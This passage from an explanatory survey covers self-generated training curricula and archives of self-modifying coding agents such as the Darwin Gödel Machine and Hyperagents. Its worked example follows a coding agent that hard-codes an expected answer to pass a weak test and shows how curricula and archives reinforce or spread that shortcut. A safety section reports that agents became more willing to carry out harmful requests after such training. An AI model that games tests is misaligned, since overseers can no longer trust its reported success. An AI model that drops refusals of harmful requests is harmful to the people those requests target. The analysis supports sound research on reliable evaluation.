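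*Role-Agent* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reuses failed tasks instead of writing new ones. The agent's own model reads each failed run and assigns it a failure type, such as picking up the wrong one of several similar objects. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, 11 types were enough for all of training. The system then retrieves earlier tasks that the agent failed in similar ways and returns them to the training set. Without this component, the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 90.9% to 87.5% on ALFWorld and from 71.9% to 66.9% on WebShop, the online shopping benchmark. Because this test removed the component entirely, it doesn't show whether grouping tasks by failure type works better than repeating failed tasks without grouping them.

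### Checking that a task can be solved

An agent fails every time on an impossible task, just as it does on a very hard one, so a curriculum that collects failed tasks will also collect broken ones.

*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) avoids many of these problems by planning the solution before creating the task. A model first writes a blueprint that lists the facts an agent needs, how to combine them and what the verifier will check. The software then builds a database containing those facts and distracting records. It gets the correct answer by running the planned solution on the finished database, ignoring any figures the model wrote earlier.

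In one example, a purchasing manager asks whether suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region are "hitting the mark" this quarter. The agent has to find 96 deliveries across two pages of results, calculate that 81.25% were on time, and look up the rule that requires 90%. An agent that mistakenly used the 85% threshold from a rule about a different measure would still correctly conclude that the suppliers fall short, so checking only the conclusion would miss the error. AutoGym's verifier also checks the percentage and the threshold.

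Planning first did not prevent every fault, and many tasks in one set of 350 were evidently hard only because they were broken. At first, 57% were hard for Claude Opus 4.6, meaning that its average score over eight attempts was below 0.30. After three rounds of repair, 280 tasks remained and 39% of them were hard. The number of easy tasks, with an average score of at least 0.80, rose from about 105 to 143 even though the set shrank.

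AutoGym can also build tasks from an agent's failures. Noronha and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, often made mistakes with dates, time zones and schedules, so they generated 92 tasks on these subjects. Of these, 58.7% were still easy for the model, so correctly identifying a weakness doesn't guarantee that the resulting tasks will be hard enough to help. The system makes tasks easier when the success rate on a skill is below 0.30 and harder when it is above 0.80, but the researchers tested the effect on training only briefly, with one 8-billion-parameter model.

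SWE-growth needs less work to guarantee that each task can be solved. The software confirms that the original code passes its tests, then checks that the Injector's change makes the target tests fail without breaking the others, so undoing the change is always a valid repair.

### Selecting and refreshing tasks

A solvable task may still be too hard for the Student. Liang and colleagues therefore add a frozen Teacher, a stronger model that makes four attempts at each task the Student fails at least once. If the Student fails all four of its own attempts and the Teacher succeeds at least twice, the Student trains on the Teacher's repairs. The Student then retries the selected tasks, and GRPO trains it on those where its results are now mixed and the Teacher still does better. The Injector earns a reward when one of its bugs qualifies for either kind of training, and a penalty if the bug is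 invalid.

In a first trial, the Teacher succeeded at least once on 17 of the 47 bugs that the Student could not repair. After the Student trained briefly on the Teacher's repairs, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for three of five tasks that it had always failed before.

The full experiment started from 101 real code issues and trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the results after two rounds on a code-repair benchmark and a benchmark of command-line tasks, which the model had not trained on.

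| Method | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Student | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Self-play without a Teacher | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-play with the Teacher's repairs | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |

The lead over self-play with the Teacher's repairs is 1.8 points on one benchmark and 2.5 on the other, and may be partly luck. The standard deviations, between 1.1 and 2.2 points, came from testing the same trained models three times, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

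Refreshing the selection of GRPO tasks mattered most in the first round. Of the tasks chosen before the Student trained on the Teacher's repairs, 15.1% no longer qualified afterward, and the old selection missed 41.9% of the tasks that now did. With the old selection, success was 28.7% instead of 30.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 11.3% instead of 16.0% on TerminalBench. A task pool can therefore be out of date even when every run in the batch is fresh.

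Four attempts also give only a rough estimate of difficulty. If the Student can repair a bug 20% of the time, it will still fail all four attempts in 41% of cases, and the system will classify the bug as too hard for the Student. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the result of a single attempt can change how the system classifies a task.

### Absolute Zero

A model can also invent practice tasks without starting from failed runs. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), the same model alternates between proposing tasks and solving them, with no outside data. The tasks are small programming puzzles, such as predicting what a program will output, finding an input that gives a certain output, or writing a program that fits some examples. The software runs each program to check the task and get the correct answer.

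As the solver, the model earns a reward for a correct answer, and as the proposer it earns more for tasks that are challenging but learnable. A coefficient sets how much the proposer's reward counts relative to the solver's. A task that the model always or never solves is of little use, so the proposer has to keep changing its tasks as the solver improves.

Running the program makes the answers reliable, but it doesn't ensure the puzzles cover what users need. The model chooses everything about the puzzles except their types, which people choose.

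### Faulty verifiers, narrowing and forgetting

A curriculum depends on the verifier both to reward each attempt and to estimate how difficult the task is. One AndroidWorld task asks about recipes with black garlic, but the app contains none, and the benchmark passes an agent that declares the task impossible without opening the app. Wang, Miao and colleagues have a model write small programs that check the key steps, in this case that the agent opened the app, searched for the ingredient and found nothing. Difficulty estimates can be wrong even when the verifier works. Mitsides and colleagues found that their agent ignored a level's goal and collected easy rewards instead, which made the level seem too hard, so they had to add a large bonus for reaching the goal.

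A proposer rewarded for learnable tasks may also favour badly tested ones. Suppose an agent correctly repairs a certain kind of function in 5% of its attempts. With a thorough test, 18.5% of groups of four attempts contain both passes and failures. If the test also accepts hard-coded answers, and the agent hard-codes them in another 25% of its attempts, the pass rate rises to 30% and 75% of the groups are mixed. The badly tested task then looks four times as useful, although five of every six passes are false.

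A pool can also become too narrow. SENTINEL can practise only the weaknesses that appear in the Solver's runs and that the Controller detects, so it may miss rare situations. When Liang and colleagues increased the number of starting issues from 101 to 1,000, the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 32.0% to 33.3%, but the score on TerminalBench fell from 17.5% to 16.1%. The drop is small compared with the variation between tests, but the extra repair practice evidently didn't help with other work.

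Training on current weaknesses can erode skills that the agent no longer practises. After one round of SWE-growth, the Student solved 65 benchmark tasks that it had previously failed, and failed 44 that it had previously solved. Some of these changes must be chance, since an agent's result on the same task can vary between runs. To limit forgetting, SENTINEL keeps its original tasks in the pool, SWE-growth mixes earlier successful runs into the Student's training, and Mitsides and colleagues reserve 20% of practice for the full game.

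### Safety after practice on self-chosen tasks

Such pools rarely give models practice in refusing harmful requests. Shao and colleagues tested models trained on self-generated tasks and on a failure-based curriculum, comparing each with the model it started from.

The first models tested were four published Absolute Zero models, which started from Qwen models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. The safe rate is the share of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench that did not produce a harmful answer. The two coding models were also asked for 160 pieces of malicious software.

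| Starting model | Safe rate, before and after | Refusal of malicious coding requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 7B general | 64.0% → 59.5% | not tested |
| 14B general | 64.8% → 57.0% | not tested |
| 7B coding | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| 14B coding | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

The smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of the 160 coding requests to refusing one. All four models also became less safe on two other sets of harmful requests. These models often complied with harmful requests at the start, so the results don't show how a model with strong safety training would fare. But an instruction-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters also became less safe after it trained on generated planning tasks.

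SEAgent is closer to the failure-based pools. It operates a computer through the screen, finds the part of a recent run that caused it to fail, and practises that part with tasks of increasing difficulty. After this training, the share of risky test tasks that ended in an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. On phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal information, it rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. In one case, a user asked it to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media. SEAgent refused before the training and began editing the video afterwards.

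Shao and colleagues interpret this as the agent losing its awareness of risk and becoming fixated on completing tasks. The agent might also complete more unsafe tasks simply because it has become better at using a computer, but this can't be the whole explanation, since it also intended unsafe actions more often in most categories. Each category probably contains few tasks, and in one of them, tests meant to block automated visitors, unsafe completions fell from 44.4% to 12.5%.

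The experiments also don't include a comparison with the same amount of training on human-written tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety training too, so self-generated tasks and failure-based curricula may not be the specific cause. Either way, a developer who measured only task success would miss the change. Shao and colleagues recommend running safety tests on every update before deployment.

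### The shipping task leaves the pool

Suppose the coding agent's developers put the shipping-cost task in a pool, and its only test is a 3 kg parcel to zone 2. At first the agent sometimes hard-codes 14.50 and passes, and sometimes tries to fix the formula and fails. The groups of four attempts contain both passes and failures, so the curriculum selects the task and GRPO makes hard-coding more likely. Soon all four attempts in a group pass.

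From then on, pricing counts as a skill the agent has mastered. SENTINEL's filter would discard the group because every attempt passed, and its Controller would lower the priority of pricing errors. SWE-growth would not ask the Teacher to attempt the task. AutoGym would generate harder pricing problems, perhaps with more zones and discounts, but if their tests also showed the expected price, the agent could hard-code those answers too. A false success in a memory or skill library leaves a record that a developer might find, but here the task stops coming up, so the agent stops practising a formula it never learned to repair.

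Prioritised level replay would eventually draw the task again because the agent had not tried it for a while, but the agent would pass the same test again. The developers would have to add another parcel to the test, such as 5 kg to zone 4, for the task to count as a failure and return to regular practice.

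## Archives of earlier agent versions

An archive stores earlier versions of the agent, which the search modifies to make new ones. The alternative, hill climbing, keeps only the best version, so it can discard one that would have led to a better agent later. Suppose a coding agent replaces its editing tool with one that can change single lines instead of whole files, but a bug in the new tool lowers the agent's score from 40% to 35%. Hill climbing would discard this version, even though fixing the bug in the next one might have raised the score to 50%.

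Researchers call a weak version a stepping stone if it leads to a strong one. Nobody can reliably predict which versions will become stepping stones, so an archive keeps many weak versions.

### From novelty search to program databases

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search in 2008. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal in a maze. When they scored robots by distance from the goal, the search usually got stuck in dead ends close to it. Novelty search ignored the goal and rewarded robots for finishing far from where earlier robots had finished, and it reached the goal much more often. The method needs an archive because novelty depends on what earlier candidates did.

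MAP-Elites, published by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune in 2015, reintroduces the performance score. The designer picks a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their possible values into a grid. The archive holds the highest-scoring candidate found so far for each cell. A new candidate competes only with the one in its own cell, so a tall robot can stay in the archive even if every short robot is faster.

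Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) keeps an archive of programs written by a language model, divided into separate populations called islands. FunSearch puts a few earlier programs from one island into a prompt, the model writes a new one, and FunSearch runs, scores and stores it. From time to time, it empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a program from a surviving island. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), can edit much larger programs and optimise several scores at once, and its database combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites.

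Both systems produced new mathematical results, but their entries are solutions to a given problem. A better solution gives the model a better example to work from, but doesn't change the software that prompts the model. In an archive of coding agents, each entry is an agent that can write the code for a new one.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003), rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected reward. Nobody can prove this for an ordinary change to a coding agent, such as giving it a new search tool. Ren and colleagues describe a more practical method from the 1990s, the success-story algorithm, which undoes self-modifications that haven't increased the rate of reward in the long run. It backtracks along a single chain of versions, so it doesn't explore several side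 by side.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a benchmark test and the chain with a growing tree. Each entry in its archive is a complete coding agent, made of Python code for its prompts, tools and workflow. The language model inside the agent is frozen. The first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing files or overwriting them in full.

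In each iteration, the software draws a parent agent from the archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, including the attempted fix and the hidden tests. It proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, which becomes its child. The method assumes that an agent that gets better at benchmark tasks also gets better at modifying its own code, since both are programming.

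The child enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase. It doesn't need to score higher than its parent or reach any minimum score.

Testing happens in stages to save money. Every child first attempts 10 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. If it shows it can edit code, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140. Sixty tasks cost about $350, and a full run of 80 iterations took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

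### Choosing a parent

For an agent $i$ with score $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ children that can still edit code, the software calculates

$$s_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(\alpha_i - \alpha_0)}}, \qquad h_i = \frac{1}{1 + n_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i h_i}{\sum_j s_j h_j}$$

with $\lambda = 10$ and $\alpha_0 = 0.5$. The first term, $s_i$, rises steeply with the score around 50%. The second, $h_i$, shrinks as the agent has more children, and $p_i$ is the chance that the software draws the agent as a parent. Only agents with a perfect score are excluded.

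Suppose the archive contains three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | $s_i$ | $h_i$ | $s_i h_i$ | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 35% |
| B | 40% | 1 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.134 | 48% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 1.000 | 0.047 | 17% |

Agent B is the most likely to be chosen as the parent. Agent A has a higher score, but the search has already tried four modifications of it, which lowers its chance. If the formula ignored the number of children, the chances would be 61% for A, 33% for B and 6% for C. Agent C's chance is small but never zero, so the search can always return to it.

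The formula counts only working children, so an agent that produces only broken ones keeps the full bonus for having no children, and the search may continue selecting it.

### What the archive adds

To find out which parts of the method matter, Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions of it. One always modified the best agent so far. Another had the original agent write every modification, so the agent writing them never got better. The last had no archive and always modified the latest working version.

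| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-improvement | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages. These scores come from subsets of each benchmark, and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and o3-mini, from early 2025. The scores are now outdated, but the comparison between the versions is still informative.

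Removing the archive hurt performance the most. Without one, each modification builds on the last even when the last was bad, and on Polyglot the final agent was no better than the first. Always choosing the best agent recovered over half of the gain on both benchmarks. The remaining 10 points on SWE-bench are evidence for also branching from weaker agents. The winning agent's history supports this too, because two of its ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that always modified the best agent would not have built on either.

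Zhang and colleagues repeated the full method only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. They report no repeats on SWE-bench, so some of the 10-point difference could be luck. All versions ran for the same number of iterations, but a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for a run without self-improvement or one without an archive. One likely reason is that 51.3% of the full method's agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in each of the other two versions, so more of its agents went on to the longer tests.

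The winning agents had learned to view part of a file, replace single strings, and make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used during the search, the agent from the SWE-bench run solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The Polyglot agent barely gained from a change of model, with 36.8% against 35.6%. Zhang and colleagues note that the system never modifies its language model or the rules that choose parents and maintain the archive.

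### Hyperagents and editable improvement procedures

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step in which o1 reads a failure and decides what to change is also fixed, and it is written for coding. The method assumes that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at editing its own code. That assumption doesn't hold for a task like reviewing papers.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which involved some of the same researchers, puts the improvement procedure into the program that the agent can edit. A hyperagent has a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself. The meta agent starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the codebase, but it has access to the archive and earlier test results. The rule for choosing parents stays fixed and resembles the earlier one, except that the midpoint $\alpha_0$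 is now the average score of the best three agents. For agents A, B and C, the midpoint would be 37%, and C's chance of selection would rise from 17% to 26%.

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the new system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. During the same run, each system also tried to improve at predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and at writing reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's behaviour during training. The table shows median scores on new tasks over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

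| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the differences. The starting agent scored 0.0 because it didn't produce answers in the required format, so part of the improvement was learning to format them. Hyperagents' lead over the version adapted by hand was not statistically significant, but they didn't need manual adaptation.

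The researchers tested whether the meta agents had learned something general by moving them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 iterations to improve a task agent that scored 0.0. The original meta agent's median improvement was 0.0, while those from earlier hyperagent runs improved the score by 0.630. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620 and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent.

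The transferred meta agents had written themselves a performance log and a persistent memory, which gave them an episodic memory of the archive they belonged to. In one memory entry, they recorded that version 55 had the best accuracy at paper review but rejected too many papers, and that version 64 was better balanced. In a later entry, they attributed a drop in accuracy to an over-correction in version 65.

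The head start mattered less in longer runs. After 200 iterations with meta agents that could again modify themselves, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and fresh ones 0.610, which was not a significant difference. The researchers say they have not established unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The agents do not control the tasks, the tests or, in the main experiments, the choice of parents, which the researchers describe as safer and more stable but also limiting.

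### Judging an agent by its descendants

Both systems choose parent agents largely by the agents' own scores. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) question whether an agent's score predicts how good its descendants will be. After each search, they compared the numbers the method had used to choose parents with the best score each agent's descendants reached. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot.

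Their alternative pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade. If the clade of agent $a$ has passed $n_s^C(a)$ tests and failed $n_f^C(a)$, its estimated value is the share it passed. To leave room for exploration, the software draws a random number for each agent,

$$\theta_a \sim \text{Beta}\big(\tau(1 + n_s^C(a)),\; \tau(1 + n_f^C(a))\big)$$

and modifies the agent with the highest draw. The draws centre on roughly the share of tests passed and spread less widely when there are more results. This method is known as Thompson sampling. The factor $\tau$ grows as the budget runs out, so the search explores more at the start.

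Suppose agent D passes 30 of 60 tests and its two children pass 15 each. Agent E passes only 24, but its children pass 30 and 33. D has the higher score, but its clade has passed 60 of 180 tests (33%), while E's has passed 87 (48%). The software would almost always draw a higher number for E.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine tests agents one task at a time and can stop testing an agent after a few failures. It creates a new agent whenever $N^{0.6}$ is at least the number of existing agents, where $N$ is the number of tests run so far. With 800 tests, it can create about 55 agents, whereas a system that gave each agent 60 tests could test only 13.

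The pooled estimate predicted the success of descendants better than the agents' own scores did, with correlations of 0.778 and 0.626. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues left the branch containing the best descendant out of each estimate. The correlations give more weight to agents with more tests. Without this weighting, the correlation on SWE-bench falls to 0.512, not far above the 0.406 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

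With 800 tests each and the same starting agent, the results were as follows.

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, which builds on its best version | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

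The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60. The saving in computing time is much clearer, although some of it comes from running tests and modifications in parallel rather than from the choice of parents. In a larger search with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The final agent also solved 40.1% of tasks from a related benchmark it had not seen, against 34.8% for the starting agent.

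Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew the true value of every clade could behave like a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that every self-modification uses the same amount. The system they built only estimates each clade's value. It also does not change the model's weights, which the researchers propose to do next.

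### Using stored runs to write modifications

An archive also contains the runs behind each score, but most systems make little use of them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, note that earlier methods base each modification on one agent's failure at one task. Their system chooses parents the same way as the Huxley-Gödel Machine but adds two ways to write a modification. The agent can look at its runs on two tasks to find a weakness that affects both. It can also look at how an agent from another branch handled the same task. If the other agent succeeded where it failed, it works out what the other agent did differently and adapts the idea to its own code.

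The system tends to give agents tasks that other agents have already failed, so that such comparisons are possible. The comparisons need no extra tests because the runs are already in the archive.

On Polyglot, the method raised the score of an open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing its weights. The resulting program also worked with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 96.9%. Liu and colleagues also simulated the search and found that the method reached good agents faster, but they chose how much more likely a comparison was to produce a correct fix. The simulation therefore estimates how much such an advantage would help, and evidence that it exists has to come from the benchmarks.

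### Predicting the effect of a change

Pooling results across a clade doesn't help judge an untested modification. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, point out that a new agent has no passes or failures, so its Beta draw is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the modification contains.

One system uses a simple predictor to choose which modified agents to test. Before each search, researchers tested 96 modifications of an agent's program on 16 tasks, four times each. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the share of tasks a modified agent will solve from its parent's score and eight numbers computed from the text of the modification. During the search, the system proposes eight modifications at a time, tests only the one with the highest prediction, and keeps the best four agents in its archive.

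| Method | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, Polyglot | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 81.2% | 82.3% | 22.0% | 57.4% |
| Best of the 96 modifications | 82.8% | 85.1% | 24.2% | 60.6% |
| Prediction from the parent's score alone | 84.2% | 85.3% | 23.0% | 60.4% |
| Huxley-Gödel selection | 85.1% | 86.5% | 25.7% | 64.0% |
| Full predictor | 87.0% | 86.6% | 28.4% | 65.2% |

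The scores are averages over 12 runs on tasks that the search didn't use, and all the search methods had the same number of tests. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, the predictor scores 1.9 points higher than Huxley-Gödel selection. The 95% interval is −0.9 to 4.7, so the two may be equally good. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same problems, the gap is 0.1 points.

The predictions were weak, with a rank correlation to measured results of between 0.18 and 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Even so, the predictor's search tested only 24 new agents, while Huxley-Gödel selection tested 144 or 176. But preparing the predictor used most of its budget. Darzi and colleagues list as limits a linear formula that stays fixed during the search, a small archive and the use of only two models.

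Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, added a more elaborate predictor to Hyperagents. A language model reads the archive, the parent's results and the proposed change, then predicts the outcome of each task. If the predicted total is lower than the parent's actual score, the meta agent sees the forecast and gets one chance to revise the change. The software then tests the child regardless of the forecast.

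The predictor is also a program that the meta agent can edit. Every five generations, the meta agent writes a new version using past forecasts and actual results. The new version replaces the current one only if it forecasts the next five generations more accurately.

Xie and colleagues measured performance by taking the best score so far at each generation and averaging it over the run, so finding good agents early raises the result. On Polyglot, the median over five runs was 0.306 with the predictor and 0.210 with Hyperagents, a gain of 46%. Forecasting uses extra tokens, and with equal token budgets the gain was 10.9%. On 166 new tasks, the final agents from the runs with the predictor solved 22 more than the starting agent, while those from Hyperagents solved 9 more. The gains were smaller elsewhere, such as 5.9% on paper review.

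Revising every change once without a forecast did worse than doing so with one, so the forecasts helped beyond allowing a second attempt. A predictor that had learned from paper review and robotics also helped with maths grading, raising accuracy on 100 new tasks by 4 points over a fresh predictor.

The revision rule is hard to reconcile with the reason for keeping an archive. It calls for a revision whenever a change seems likely to lower the score, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent descended from two such changes. Xie and colleagues say the next problem is to build a predictor that recognises changes that bring little at first but make larger gains possible later.

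Small differences in the rule for choosing parents may also matter. Xie and colleagues say they use the rule from Hyperagents, but their penalty for a parent with $n$ children is $e^{-(n/8)^3}$ instead of $1/(1+n)$. A parent with four children keeps 88% of its weight under their formula and 20% under the Hyperagents formula, so a search with the milder penalty would concentrate much more on its best agents.

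### The shipping task in an archive

The shipping-cost run leaves little trace in an archive. Suppose the task is one of the 60 on which the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each agent, and an agent passes it by hard-coding 14.50. The agent's total rises from 24 passes to 25, and its weight as a parent rises by about 13%. The model that proposes improvements reads only failed runs, so nobody examines this one again. Any weakness that kept the agent from repairing the formula goes undiagnosed, at least on this task.

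An agent's children inherit its code but not its runs, so they may not repeat a shortcut that the language model happened to take once. But if the code caused the shortcut, for example through a new instruction to get the failing test to pass by any means, every descendant inherits that cause until a modification removes it. Under the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule, each of the descendants' false successes also raises the value of the ancestor that introduced the instruction.

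The comparisons in the Mendel Gödel Machine could spread the shortcut to an unrelated branch. When an agent on that branch fails to repair the formula, the system may show it the hard-coded run as a successful attempt at the same task and ask it to adopt whatever made that run succeed.

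## When the scores in an archive mislead

A search evaluates the agents in its archive by their scores, which researchers call fitness. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, chooses parents using only each agent's score and its number of working children. An error in a score changes which agents have descendants, and those descendants inherit code that the search favoured for the wrong reason.

### Choosing the luckiest agent

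Suppose an archive holds 20 agents that would each solve 30% of tasks in the long run, and each is scored on 50 tasks. The standard error of such a score, the typical size of its chance variation, is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 / 50} \approx 0.065$, or 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors, or 12 points, above the true rate. The top agent would therefore score about 42%, even though it is no better than the other 19.

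Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula, an agent that scored 42% is 2.6 times as likely to become a parent as one that scored 30%, if neither has children. Once the first agent has two working children, its weight falls below that of a 30% agent with none, which limits the damage from a lucky score. A search that always modifies its highest-scoring agent keeps building on the lucky one until a child beats 42%. A child with a true success rate of 36% would do so less than one time in five.

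Usually some agents really are better than others. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a standard result from statistics to work out how much of the winner's lead is real. If the candidates' true abilities have standard deviation $s$ and their individual measurement errors have standard deviation $e$, the best of $K$ candidates overstates its ability on average by

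$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K, \qquad \sigma^2 = s^2 + e^2, \qquad h^2 = \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $\kappa_K$ is the average highest value among $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four draws and 1.87 for 20. In the example above $s = 0$, so $h^2 = 0$ and the whole lead is error. If the agents' true success rates also had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, half of the highest-scoring agent's lead would be real. That agent would score about 47% and have a true rate of about 39%.

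The formula leaves out errors that all candidates share, since these don't affect which one wins. Agents with a common parent tend to solve the same tasks, so their errors overlap. In Hu and Tang's experiments, errors that differed between candidates made up 44% to 60% of the error variance.

### Reported gains and real gains

Hu and Tang tested this on small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' messages and solving school maths problems. In each generation the model wrote four new versions, and the software kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of 16, 64 or 256 items. The researchers also scored the final version on 600 items the loop had never used.

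With 16 items, the loop's own final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its score on unused items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. On the bank messages, the 16-item loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points, while accuracy on the unused items fell by 0.6 points. Scoring on 256 items also led to better results on the question task, where the smaller model's real gain was 24.2 points, compared with 13.7 with 16 items. On school maths, the larger set made no clear difference.

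These loops keep a single version. GEPA, a program that improves prompts, keeps a pool of candidates, so it is closer to an archive. When it started from a strong program and scored candidates on 16 items, the reported gains were 25.0 points on both the question task and the bank messages, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. Where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicts. One likely reason it exceeded the prediction is that GEPA had already used the same 16 items to decide which candidates entered the pool.

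Neither test involved coding agents. Hu and Tang expect a larger bias when repeated runs vary more, as they often do with agents.

### Fifty tasks and the whole benchmark

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50-task subset used in the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored 14.0% and 14.2%, so the subset was not easier for it. The measured improvement was 24.0 points on the subset and 16.5 on the full benchmark. The best agent's 7.3-point gap is only about one standard error for 50 tasks, so it could be due to chance alone, but selecting the best of many agents by their subset scores makes the winner's subset score likely to exceed its full-benchmark score.

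Overfitting may also contribute. The model that proposes modifications reads failures from the same tasks used to score the children, so a modification may help more with those tasks than with others.

Zhang and colleagues found the same gap with Hyperagents, whose median over five runs was 34.0% on the subset and 26.7% on the full benchmark. But here the starting agent had also scored higher on the subset, at 14.0% against 8.4%. The improvement was 20.0 points on the subset and 18.3 on the full benchmark, so most of the gap came from the choice of tasks rather than from selection. Researchers need the starting agent's scores as well as the winning agent's to distinguish these cases.

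Scores can also be too low. On Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine first tests an agent on ten tasks and continues only if it solves more than four. If those ten were a random sample, an agent with a true success rate of 30.7% would pass this stage only about 16% of the time. Hyperagents uses the same two stages and, when an agent fails the first, counts the remaining tasks as failures. An agent that solves four of the first ten therefore scores below 10% and rarely becomes a parent.

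### Transfer to other models and benchmarks

Luck on one set of tasks shouldn't help an agent on another. Zhang and colleagues therefore took the best agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine's searches and tested them with other language models and on the benchmark that each agent's search had not used.

| Search that produced the agent | Test | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
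| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench agent's improvement is clearly real, since on Polyglot it came within two points of the agent the search had selected on Polyglot itself. The evidence for the Polyglot agent is much weaker, because that agent gained 16.5 points with o3-mini, the model used to score it during the search, but little more than one point with either Claude model. Zhang and colleagues cite both sets of results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models. For Polyglot, it seems at least as likely that the search found changes that mainly suited o3-mini.

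Another search used only Python tasks from Polyglot. In the other programming languages, its agent did about as well as an agent from a search on all the languages.

### New, harder and different tasks

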